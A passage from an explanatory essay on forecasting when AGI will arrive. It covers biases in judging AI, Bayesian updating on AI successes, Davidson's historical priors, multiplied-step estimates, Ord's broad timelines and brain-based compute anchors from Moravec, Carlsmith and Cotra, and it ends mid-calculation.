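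Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge reasoning in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*. They gave 129 students two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills, one written by an AI model from the Chinese company Baidu and the other by a student. The passages had no labels, but about nine in ten participants correctly guessed which was the AI's. The 80 participants who had been taught about logical reasoning beforehand gave the AI's passage an average of 3.46 out of 5 and the student's 3.78. The other 49 gave them 3.56 and 4.20. In a second part of the study, with 204 questionnaires, half of the participants rated the AI's passage lower and 32% rated it higher.

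Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of AI's logic influenced their ratings, but the evidence is weak. They used only one pair of passages, and the passages themselves differed. The AI's was clearly structured but included made-up evidence, while the student's was livelier but poorly reasoned. One of their tables also appears to contradict their conclusion, because people who preferred the AI's passage had a lower average opinion of AI's logic (3.46) than those who preferred the student's (3.76). Either the columns are mislabeled or the relationship is the opposite of what the paper claims.

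These experiments all measured attitudes and evaluations. None asked people when AI would reach a milestone, and no published study appears to link people's belief in human uniqueness to their timelines. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes close, since it asked AI researchers and the public when, if ever, AI could have each of eight mental capacities, including intelligence and free will. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* asked how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence or become conscious, but not when. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' ratings averaged 2.62 for moral intelligence and 2.28 for consciousness.

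Differences between groups of forecasters can't show whether belief in human uniqueness changes a forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 30 years away among researchers from Asia and 74 years away among those from North America. Different cultural attitudes to human uniqueness might explain this, but so might differences in training or optimism about technology, and the regional figures alone can't separate these explanations. To help find out, researchers could have some people read about AI and others about trees, as Santoro and Monin did, and then ask both groups for the probability that a clearly defined milestone will arrive by 2040.

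### What a result should do to the belief

Even without such a study, forecasters can work out how much their own belief in a barrier should change when AI succeeds at something. Suppose that in 2024 Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that machines lack something essential, which he takes to be the originality needed to solve problems that have defeated experts. He then estimates how likely an AI is to prove a famous open conjecture by the end of 2026. He puts the chance at 10% if machines lack originality, since the proof might need only patience, and at 60% if they don't.

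If the proof appears, he multiplies each view's probability by the chance it gave to the result:

- Machines lack something essential: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02
- They don't: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

Williams reported that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Ben should therefore now give the first view a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.48) = 4%, which changes his timeline for a milestone that requires this kind of originality.

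| Chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of | No barrier | 20% chance of a barrier | 4% chance of a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| 2060 | 90% | 72% | 86% |
| 2100 | 95% | 76% | 91% |

His median moves from about 2046 back to 2041. This shift counts only the proof's effect on the barrier. The proof might also persuade him that AI is progressing faster than he thought, which would bring all the dates forward.

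If no proof had appeared by the end of 2026, Ben should have become more confident in the barrier. The same calculation with 90% and 40% in place of 10% and 60% gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 36%. Each outcome had a 50% chance beforehand, and the average of 4% and 36% is the 20% he started with, so one result can raise his confidence only if the other would lower it.

Suppose Ben sees the proof and decides that proving conjectures never needed originality. In effect, he is changing his 10% to 60%. Both views then predict the proof equally well, so his belief in a barrier stays at 20%. This may be an honest correction, since people do learn that a task was less demanding than they thought. But if he does this after every success, his belief no longer predicts that AI will fail at anything.

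The size of the update depends on what machines are supposed to lack. If Ben thought they lacked practical judgement instead of originality, he might have given the proof a 50% chance even assuming he was right about what they lacked. His credence would then fall only from 20% to 17%. Proofs of new theorems by similar methods are closely related evidence, so treating them as independent would make him far too confident.

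### Reading too much into a success

Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by treating a machine too much like a person. They may assume that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also learn to order bread for a café. This kind of inference would be safe for a human mathematician, because human abilities tend to go together, but it has not been safe for AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They read too much into an AI's success at tasks people find hard and its failure at tasks people find easy. A forecaster might hear about the theorem and conclude that AI can run a company, or hear about the 3,000 rubber gloves and conclude that it can't do serious mathematics. A study by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan addresses the same problem. As MIT's *Large language models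 don't behave like people* explains, we form beliefs about what other people know from what we have seen them do, and we expect language models to follow the same pattern.

Exams are especially misleading measures of AI ability. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and a person with that score would probably make a competent junior lawyer. The exam doesn't test whether someone can remember a client's instructions for a month, because most people who can pass it can also do that.

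A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks, before seeing any exam score, that there is a 30% chance an AI can do a certain job. Among people, 90% of those who can do the job get a high score on the exam, and only 10% of those who can't do it get one. If the AI gets a high score and the forecaster applies these figures to it, the chance that it can do the job rises to 79%. But developers may have trained the AI on thousands of similar questions, so it would have a 75% chance of a high score even if it couldn't do the job. In that case, the chance that it can do the job rises only to 34%.

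Millière and Rathkopf warn against correcting one of these biases by adopting the other. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote about similar disputes over animal minds that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". For a forecaster, this means separately testing each ability a job requires, since a system may have some but not others.

### Human advantages that can be measured

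People may have advantages over machines that take a long time to overcome, and it isn't exceptionalism to point these out if we can test them. The advantage critics mention most often is that people learn from few examples, as children do when they learn to talk. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi suggests that a child recognises a pattern, while a language model relies on large amounts of data.

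Chen and colleagues reply that less efficient learning doesn't imply less intelligence. A chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who needed only a year. This is a good reply for skills that a model can practise as much as it needs before anyone uses it. A model can play millions of games of chess and read more contracts than any lawyer. The reply is less convincing for work where every situation is partly new and there are few chances to learn. An agent running a café, for example, can't make thousands of wrong bread orders while it learns how much to buy.

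The claim also combines two things that need separate tests: how much data a system needs to become generally competent, and how much a competent system needs to learn a new task. People need far less data than models for the first, but the difference may be smaller for the second. Lampinen's models needed only a few examples in a prompt to match people who had been trained on the same kind of sentence. Researchers can test this directly by giving people and models the same ten examples of an unfamiliar task and measuring how well each does on the next hundred.

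A human advantage like this mainly moves a forecast's dates later for the jobs that depend on it. It would justify a cap on what AI is predicted to do only if there were reason to think engineers could never remove the advantage.

Korteling and colleagues suggest another advantage, in perception and movement. Tying shoelaces involves many millions of signals from the eyes, muscles, tendons and inner ear, and we do it without thinking. Evolution has been improving these skills for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for only a very short time, so it should be easier for machines to overtake us in mathematics than in housework. That prediction is testable, and so far it has held up quite well. It doesn't explain why AI also runs online shops badly, since that work requires no physical skill.

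### Naming the achievement in advance

To check whether a belief in human uniqueness is testable, forecasters can write down in advance what achievement would change their minds. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to the view that machines lack practical judgement and always will. Their test might be whether, by the end of 2028, an AI has run an online shop for a year without human help and made at least as much money as the median human founder who starts with the same budget. The comparison with human founders matters because most new businesses struggle, and failing a test that most people would also fail wouldn't show that machines lack something people have.

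The forecaster then has to say how likely the AI is to succeed on each view. They might give it a 5% chance if machines lack judgement and a 40% chance if they don't. Their 30% probability that machines lack judgement should then fall to about 5% if the AI succeeds and rise to about 40% if it fails. They should also write down what won't count against a success. For example, they might accept one even if the AI makes decisions in a way no shopkeeper would, as long as it obeys the law and nobody secretly helps it.

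Someone confident that AGI is close should do the same with a failure. If they expect AI to run shops well by 2028, they should say how far they would push back their dates if it still couldn't, and whether they would accept limited memory as an excuse.

Both should choose the task for the abilities it requires, not for how impressive it would be in a person. A harder theorem would be a poor test of practical judgement, because AI can already prove theorems that no human could and still lose money running a shop. If the AI makes the shop profitable, a forecaster who then decides that shopkeeping needed no judgement will have to explain why they gave the AI only a 5% chance of succeeding.

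## Starting probabilities from the history of technology

When Ben updated on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he started from a 20% probability that he had simply picked. A prior is the probability someone assigns before counting the evidence at hand, and every forecast of AGI depends on one. The history of technology might supply a prior for the date of AGI, though evolution can't. Forecasters can look at how often people have succeeded at comparable projects and how long it took them. The past cases they choose are called the reference class, and much of the disagreement is about which cases belong in it.

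### A rule for repeated failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

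Davidson (2021) adapted this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and heard each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Since nobody has built AGI, every year from 1956 to 2026 counts as a failure.

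Laplace's own rule is too optimistic for this purpose. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the first year of AI research would have had a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the first ten years a 91% chance. Davidson therefore used one imaginary success and k − 1 imaginary failures, which makes the chance in the first year 1/k. After n years of real failure, there is one success in k + n observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(k + n). The chance of failing for m more years is

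(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + m − 2)/(k + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

m / (k − 1 + n + m)

At the end of 2026, n is 70. Laplace's value of k = 2 then gives a chance of 10/81, about 12%, for the next ten years. With k = 100 the chance is 10/179, about 6%, and with k = 300 it is 10/379, about 3%.

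The choice of k matters so much because it describes how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Someone who chose k = 300 in 1956 gave AGI a 25% chance within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years. Seventy years of failure would hardly surprise them, so their estimate for the coming year falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, whereas Laplace's falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. A very low forecast therefore needs a reason to have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take centuries. Decades of failed attempts are not enough to justify it.

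### Choosing the past cases

Davidson used four reference classes to choose k, and considered all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
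| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson gave the most weight to ambitious technologies. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, and the cautious estimate allows for the failed fields that a list of successes leaves out. The limit from technologies under development in 2020 checks the method. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the rule implies that several will arrive within a decade, k is too low. The limit from past transformations assumes that only two comparable ones have occurred, so another is unlikely in any single year.

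The conjectures have the best data but probably the least in common with AGI. They also show how a base rate can go out of date. Davidson's figure came from problems that people solved without much help from AI, so it would be a poor guide to how long conjectures will stay open now that AI can help prove them.

Davidson settled on a range for k from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as the central value.

### When to start counting, and what to count

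The start date matters too. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and around 2000, computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, by one estimate. Applied at the end of 2026, the rule gives these chances of AGI within ten years:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.6% | 12% | 27% |
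| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

If the first-year chance is low, the start date makes little difference, because the forecaster expected failure anyway. The start date could even be 5000 BC, if people have been trying to automate their work since then, but an ancient year would count for less than a modern one because it saw far less technical progress. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the years before 1956 counted for only about 140 to 220 modern years.

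Years may also be the wrong thing to count, since a thousand researchers get more done in a year than ten researchers do. As an alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total amount of research ever done on AI as one attempt. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year in the twentieth century and after, while AI research has grown by about 11%. A year of AI research therefore contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as a year in an ordinary field (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043). In the formula, n becomes about 174 and m about 25. With k = 300, the chance for the next ten years rises from 2.6% to 5%. Laplace's 12% barely changes, because the faster growth adds to past failures as well as future attempts.

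Computing power has grown faster still. Davidson estimated that five doublings of the computing power used in the largest training run count for about as much as one doubling of total research, so a tenfold increase counts for about 11 ordinary years. Davidson assumed that the largest run in 2036 would use between 2,000 and 2 million times as much computing power as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That range gives a 7% to 13% chance of AGI by 2036. Other versions of the calculation, based on comparisons with the brain and evolution, raised the central estimate to 15%.

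These were Davidson's estimates in 2021 of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three methods, gave a 10% starting weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any method that had given AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. Accounting for AGI not having arrived by 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years are left.

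Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. A reader discussing Epoch's explanation on LessWrong called the method useless, because research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Treating AGI as equally easy to build in 1957 and 2027 is certainly unrealistic, but this matters much less than the choice of k. Davidson tested its effect by simulating projects that have to complete several steps in order. These projects had almost no chance of success at first, but after about 50 years their annual chance was within a factor of two of the simple rule's, provided both had the same chance of succeeding within a century.

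### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can list everything that has to go right for AGI to be built and multiply the probabilities, rather than compare AGI to past projects. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry for the Open Philanthropy contest. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step required by 2043 | Probability |
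|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
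| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five steps concern technology and production, and their probabilities multiply to 1.1%. The other five multiply to 38%, so someone who was certain of the first five steps but accepted the rest of the table would put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 38%. The list includes robots because the contest's definition covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work. Using the same method, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a chance of about 41% by 2100.

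Davidson's rule with k = 300 would have given about 5% for the same twenty years, more than ten times as much. The harder milestone explains part of the gap, but the method can also lower the estimate.

One danger is correlation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives a simple example of two steps that each have a 50% chance. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the chance that both succeed is 50%, not the 25% that multiplication suggests. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

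P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

A reader in an EA Forum discussion of the essay suggested that cheap AGI and a huge expansion of chip production are strongly correlated. If the estimates of 16% and 46% for these two steps ignored this, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the chance of both from 7.4% to 12.8%. The overall estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so a single pair of related steps isn't enough to make early AGI likely.

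A cause that affects every step can change the result far more. Imagine ten steps that each have a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. Now suppose that there are two equally likely kinds of future. In one, AI progress is fast and helps with everything else, so each step has a 90% chance. In the other, each has a 30% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is now

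½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ = 17%

This is almost thirty times the independent figure, although the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.4.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their probabilities conditional because they knew about this problem. Replying to critics in the EA Forum comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one of them said that several of their unconditional probabilities were far lower than the conditional ones, because they expected progress in AGI to speed up other steps. In principle, using conditional probabilities solves the problem completely. In the example with two kinds of future, the correct conditional probabilities are 60% for the first step, 75% for the second, 84% for the third and 88% for the fourth, and later ones approach 90%. Multiplying them gives the correct 17%.

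In practice, people may not raise the later probabilities enough. Carlsmith, whose argument about AI risk also multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, warns that it is hard to imagine fully what we would believe if the earlier premises turned out to be true. A forecaster who gave the first step 60% and each later one 65% would get 1.2% instead of 17%, while believing that they had allowed for the correlation. Davidson found a similarly extreme effect when applying Laplace's rule separately to independent requirements. If three requirements remain unmet after 64 years, the chance of meeting all of them within 16 more is 0.8%, even if researchers have already met 997 others. Those 997 successes don't raise the estimate, because when requirements are treated as independent, meeting some is no evidence that the rest will be easy.

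The method can also leave out alternative routes. A critic in the EA Forum comments said the estimate needlessly required every step to happen. The critic compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each to be above its own average. That gives 1/2⁵, or 3%, but the right answer is 50%, because high values can make up for low ones. Better algorithms, for example, can make up for expensive chips. The critic later acknowledged that the cost step does account for the possibility of AI much more efficient than a brain, so the comparison is too harsh for that step. But the objection still applies to other steps. For instance, AI researchers that don't need bodies could develop the robots. If there were an independent 30% chance of getting around each of the first three steps, their probabilities would rise to 72%, 58% and 41%, and the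 total would rise from 0.4% to 1.8%.

These corrections show that the 0.4% estimate is far more sensitive than it looks to small errors that all go in the same direction, but not that AGI by 2043 is likely. A list of steps is still useful for finding out where people disagree, because someone who rejects the total can say which probability they would change. But there is little evidence that multiplying long lists of steps produces accurate forecasts. Readers in the EA Forum discussion could name only a few other examples of the method, such as an estimate of whether cryonics will work.

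### Two views of technological history

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* treats history as a source of data, but people also disagree about how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this disagreement, more than any technical one, explains the dispute over whether AGI will transform society. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider it inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technology follows over the long term.

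Their main example of strong transformationalism is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. He argues that a new technology then takes over, with a steeper curve than the last, so that progress as a whole is exponential. He can therefore predict that machine and human intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s without knowing which technology will make it possible. The historian Henry Adams reasoned in a similar way more than a century ago. He took the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

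Adams's failure shows that an exponential curve in one area proves little about another, though it doesn't refute Kurzweil. Skeptics also rely on history when they expect AI to level off as other technologies have. The same disagreement appears in Davidson's calculations. Counting calendar years gives the coming decade about as much weight as the 1960s, while counting percentage increases in computing power gives much more weight to a period of rapid growth. With the same k, that choice moved the central estimate from 4% to as much as 13%.

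Two people with opposite views of history can agree on whether a model can run a shop for a year, because that is a factual question. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far if they mean that technical evidence can't settle much of the dispute. Their explanation works better for what people infer from such evidence, such as whether a failure shows a lasting limit or a problem that the next technology will solve.

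### The case for a broad timeline

Another response to so much disagreement is to spread the forecast over many dates. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should do this. The essay is about AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who makes a narrow forecast near either date has to be confident that the other expert is wrong, and Ord thinks few people are in a position to be that confident.

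Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that capable AI will be built between 2027 and 2032, another gives the same chance for 2040 to 2060, and we trust them equally. Averaging their forecasts puts at least 40% on each period. Predicting a date between the two periods, such as the mid-2030s, would be a mistake because neither expert thinks it likely.

The experts' own forecasts also cover a wider range of dates than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is known for expecting AI very soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. He put 10% on dates before 2027 and 10% on dates after 2050. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. In a July interview,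 *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

Under Ord's broad timeline, a book that takes five years to write and have an effect has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, which reduces its expected value by only a fifth. Ord also argues that uncertainty doesn't justify planning for whichever plausible date is most convenient.

Some of the disagreement that Ord relies on exists because the experts are forecasting different milestones, so averaging their forecasts would make the result too broad. A commenter on the essay accepted that timelines should be broad, but gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years and said that deferring to other experts wouldn't change this estimate much. Disagreement should widen a forecast only to the extent that the other experts might have seen something we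 missed.

### How quickly evidence should outweigh the prior

Ord's forecast is broad, but it is far earlier than the historical rule implies. Ord gives 20% for the next five years, while the rule gives 1.3% with k = 300 and less than 7% even with Laplace's k = 2. The milestones differ, but most of this gap has to come from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out of the rule, including everything about what AI systems can do. He noted that such a prior is of little use when better evidence is available.

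Evidence about current AI should quickly outweigh the prior, because the prior puts most of its probability on dates that now look surprisingly late. With k = 300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the median date for AGI is 369 years away. If AGI were centuries away, we might not expect AI in 2026 to prove famous theorems and write much of the world's software.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI as capable as today's had a 50% chance of existing by now if AGI arrives by 2036, a 30% chance if it arrives between 2037 and 2066, and a 2% chance if it arrives later or never. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on them.

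| When AGI arrives | Prior, k = 300 | After the evidence | Prior, k = 2 | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 3% | 25% | 12% | 42% |
| 2037 to 2066 | 7% | 41% | 24% | 49% |
| Later or never | 90% | 34% | 64% | 9% |

Before the evidence is considered, AGI by 2036 is almost five times as likely under Laplace's rule as under k = 300. The evidence reduces this ratio to 1.7. It is also much more useful for judging whether AGI will arrive in the near or distant future than for judging whether it will arrive in 2036 or 2046, since today's AI would be unsurprising if AGI arrived in either year.

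The forecast now depends most on the 2%. Someone who thinks that AI could easily have become this capable and then stalled for decades might use 10% instead. With k = 300, their chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 25% to 11%. Evidence can also lower a forecast. The rule makes the coming year the most likely single year for AGI, but an AI that still can't order bread reliably is probably more than a few months from doing every cognitive job.

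Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence several times. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses seven developments, including fast-growing revenue, longer software tasks and AI that writes most of the code at Anthropic. All three happened partly because AI companies concentrated on coding, where a computer can check the answers and customers pay well. If two independent findings are each five times as likely when AGI is near, they multiply the odds that it is near by 25. If the second finding follows from the first, they multiply those odds by only five. Forecasters who treat related successes as independent will therefore expect AGI too soon. They can also expect it too late, if they treat related steps toward AGI as independent.

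## Estimating the computing power needed by comparison with the brain

Unlike the history of technology, the brain provides a working example of what forecasters are trying to predict. They estimate how much computing the brain does, project when people will be able to afford machines that do as much, and use that date as their forecast for capable AI. The price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for decades, so it is easier to project than scientific discoveries.

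### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec made some of the best-known early estimates. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. Moravec writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people thought this estimate "horribly pessimistic", because AI researchers' computers ran at about 10^6 and had not become faster in 20 years.

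He later based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job is easiest to compare with a computer program. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would need 10^9 instructions per second to match the retina.
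3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. So a computer needs about 10^14 instructions per second to match the brain.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes every part of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina.

Moravec changed his forecasts over the years. In 1988 he expected human-level AI by about 2010, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with that much computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

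The hardware forecast was good. By 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do roughly 10^14 FLOP per second. But nobody knew how to program it to do what a brain does, so the hardware alone didn't produce human-level AI.

### Counting signals between neurons

Open Philanthropy wanted a more careful estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one Carlsmith relied on most counts the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends a signal by firing, and the signal reaches other neurons through connections called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how much the signal affects the neuron that receives it. A computer can imitate this by multiplying and adding numbers, so the estimate is

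10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal ≈ 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

One FLOP per signal is enough if only the strength of the synapse matters. A hundred allows for more complicated chemistry.

Another method starts with a piece of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and researchers don't know exactly what the visual cortex does. A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at body temperature. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information brain cells send each other.

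Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10%. These estimates could be badly wrong. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than most to low estimates.

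Even a perfect estimate would cover only the computing needed to run a human-level AI. Moravec's calculation left out training, which takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

### From one lifetime to the whole of evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, extended the method to training. She asks when a developer will be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

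Cotra first estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. Comparison with the brain could give several answers, depending on what we count as the brain's training. Cotra called these biological anchors and gave each a weight. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up, with an allowance for less efficient machines | 10^28 | 5% |
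| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
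| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by nervous systems since they first evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is too low | | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight. Cotra assumed that the model would use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because human designs were probably less efficient. From the proportions of existing networks, this suggested about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more examples to learn from, so the total is

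training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per example × number of examples

If the model needs about one example per parameter and each example lasts 30 seconds, the total is 10^16 examples × 30 seconds × 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 10^32 FLOP.

The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A prediction of the next word can be checked almost immediately, while a company's strategy may take years to show results. Cotra thought that AI trained on short examples could do a lot of useful work, such as answering customers' calls, but that some of the abilities needed to transform the world might take much longer examples to learn. The length of the examples was her biggest source of uncertainty, because increasing it from 30 seconds to a year multiplies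 the total computing power needed by about a million.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, and that the average one had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they did about 10^25 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, roughly 300 million years, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. The figure could be far too high, since most worms contributed little to the evolution of human intelligence. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, and because repeating evolution once might not be enough if intelligence arose on Earth only by great luck.

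### Reading off a date

The next step is to estimate when a developer could afford this much computing. Cotra used three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the computing needed about every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
- After rapid growth until 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

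If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, these trends together multiply the effective computing power a developer can afford by about 2.5 a year, or by ten every 2.6 years. Underestimating the required computing by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the forecast date less than eight years too early, at least until the trends reach their limits. This is how anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion can still produce a usable forecast.

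Combining the weights and trends, Cotra found an 8% chance that the training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. This is much earlier than Davidson's calculation from past research alone, which gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2100, although the milestones differ.

The year when a developer can afford to train a model may not be the year when somebody does it. Cotra thought her forecasting model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because regulation or missing data could delay it. She thought it understated the chance in the long run, because by then researchers would probably have found another way to build it. For the decades between, she treated the two dates as roughly the same.

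### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Growing up takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second a brain does

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

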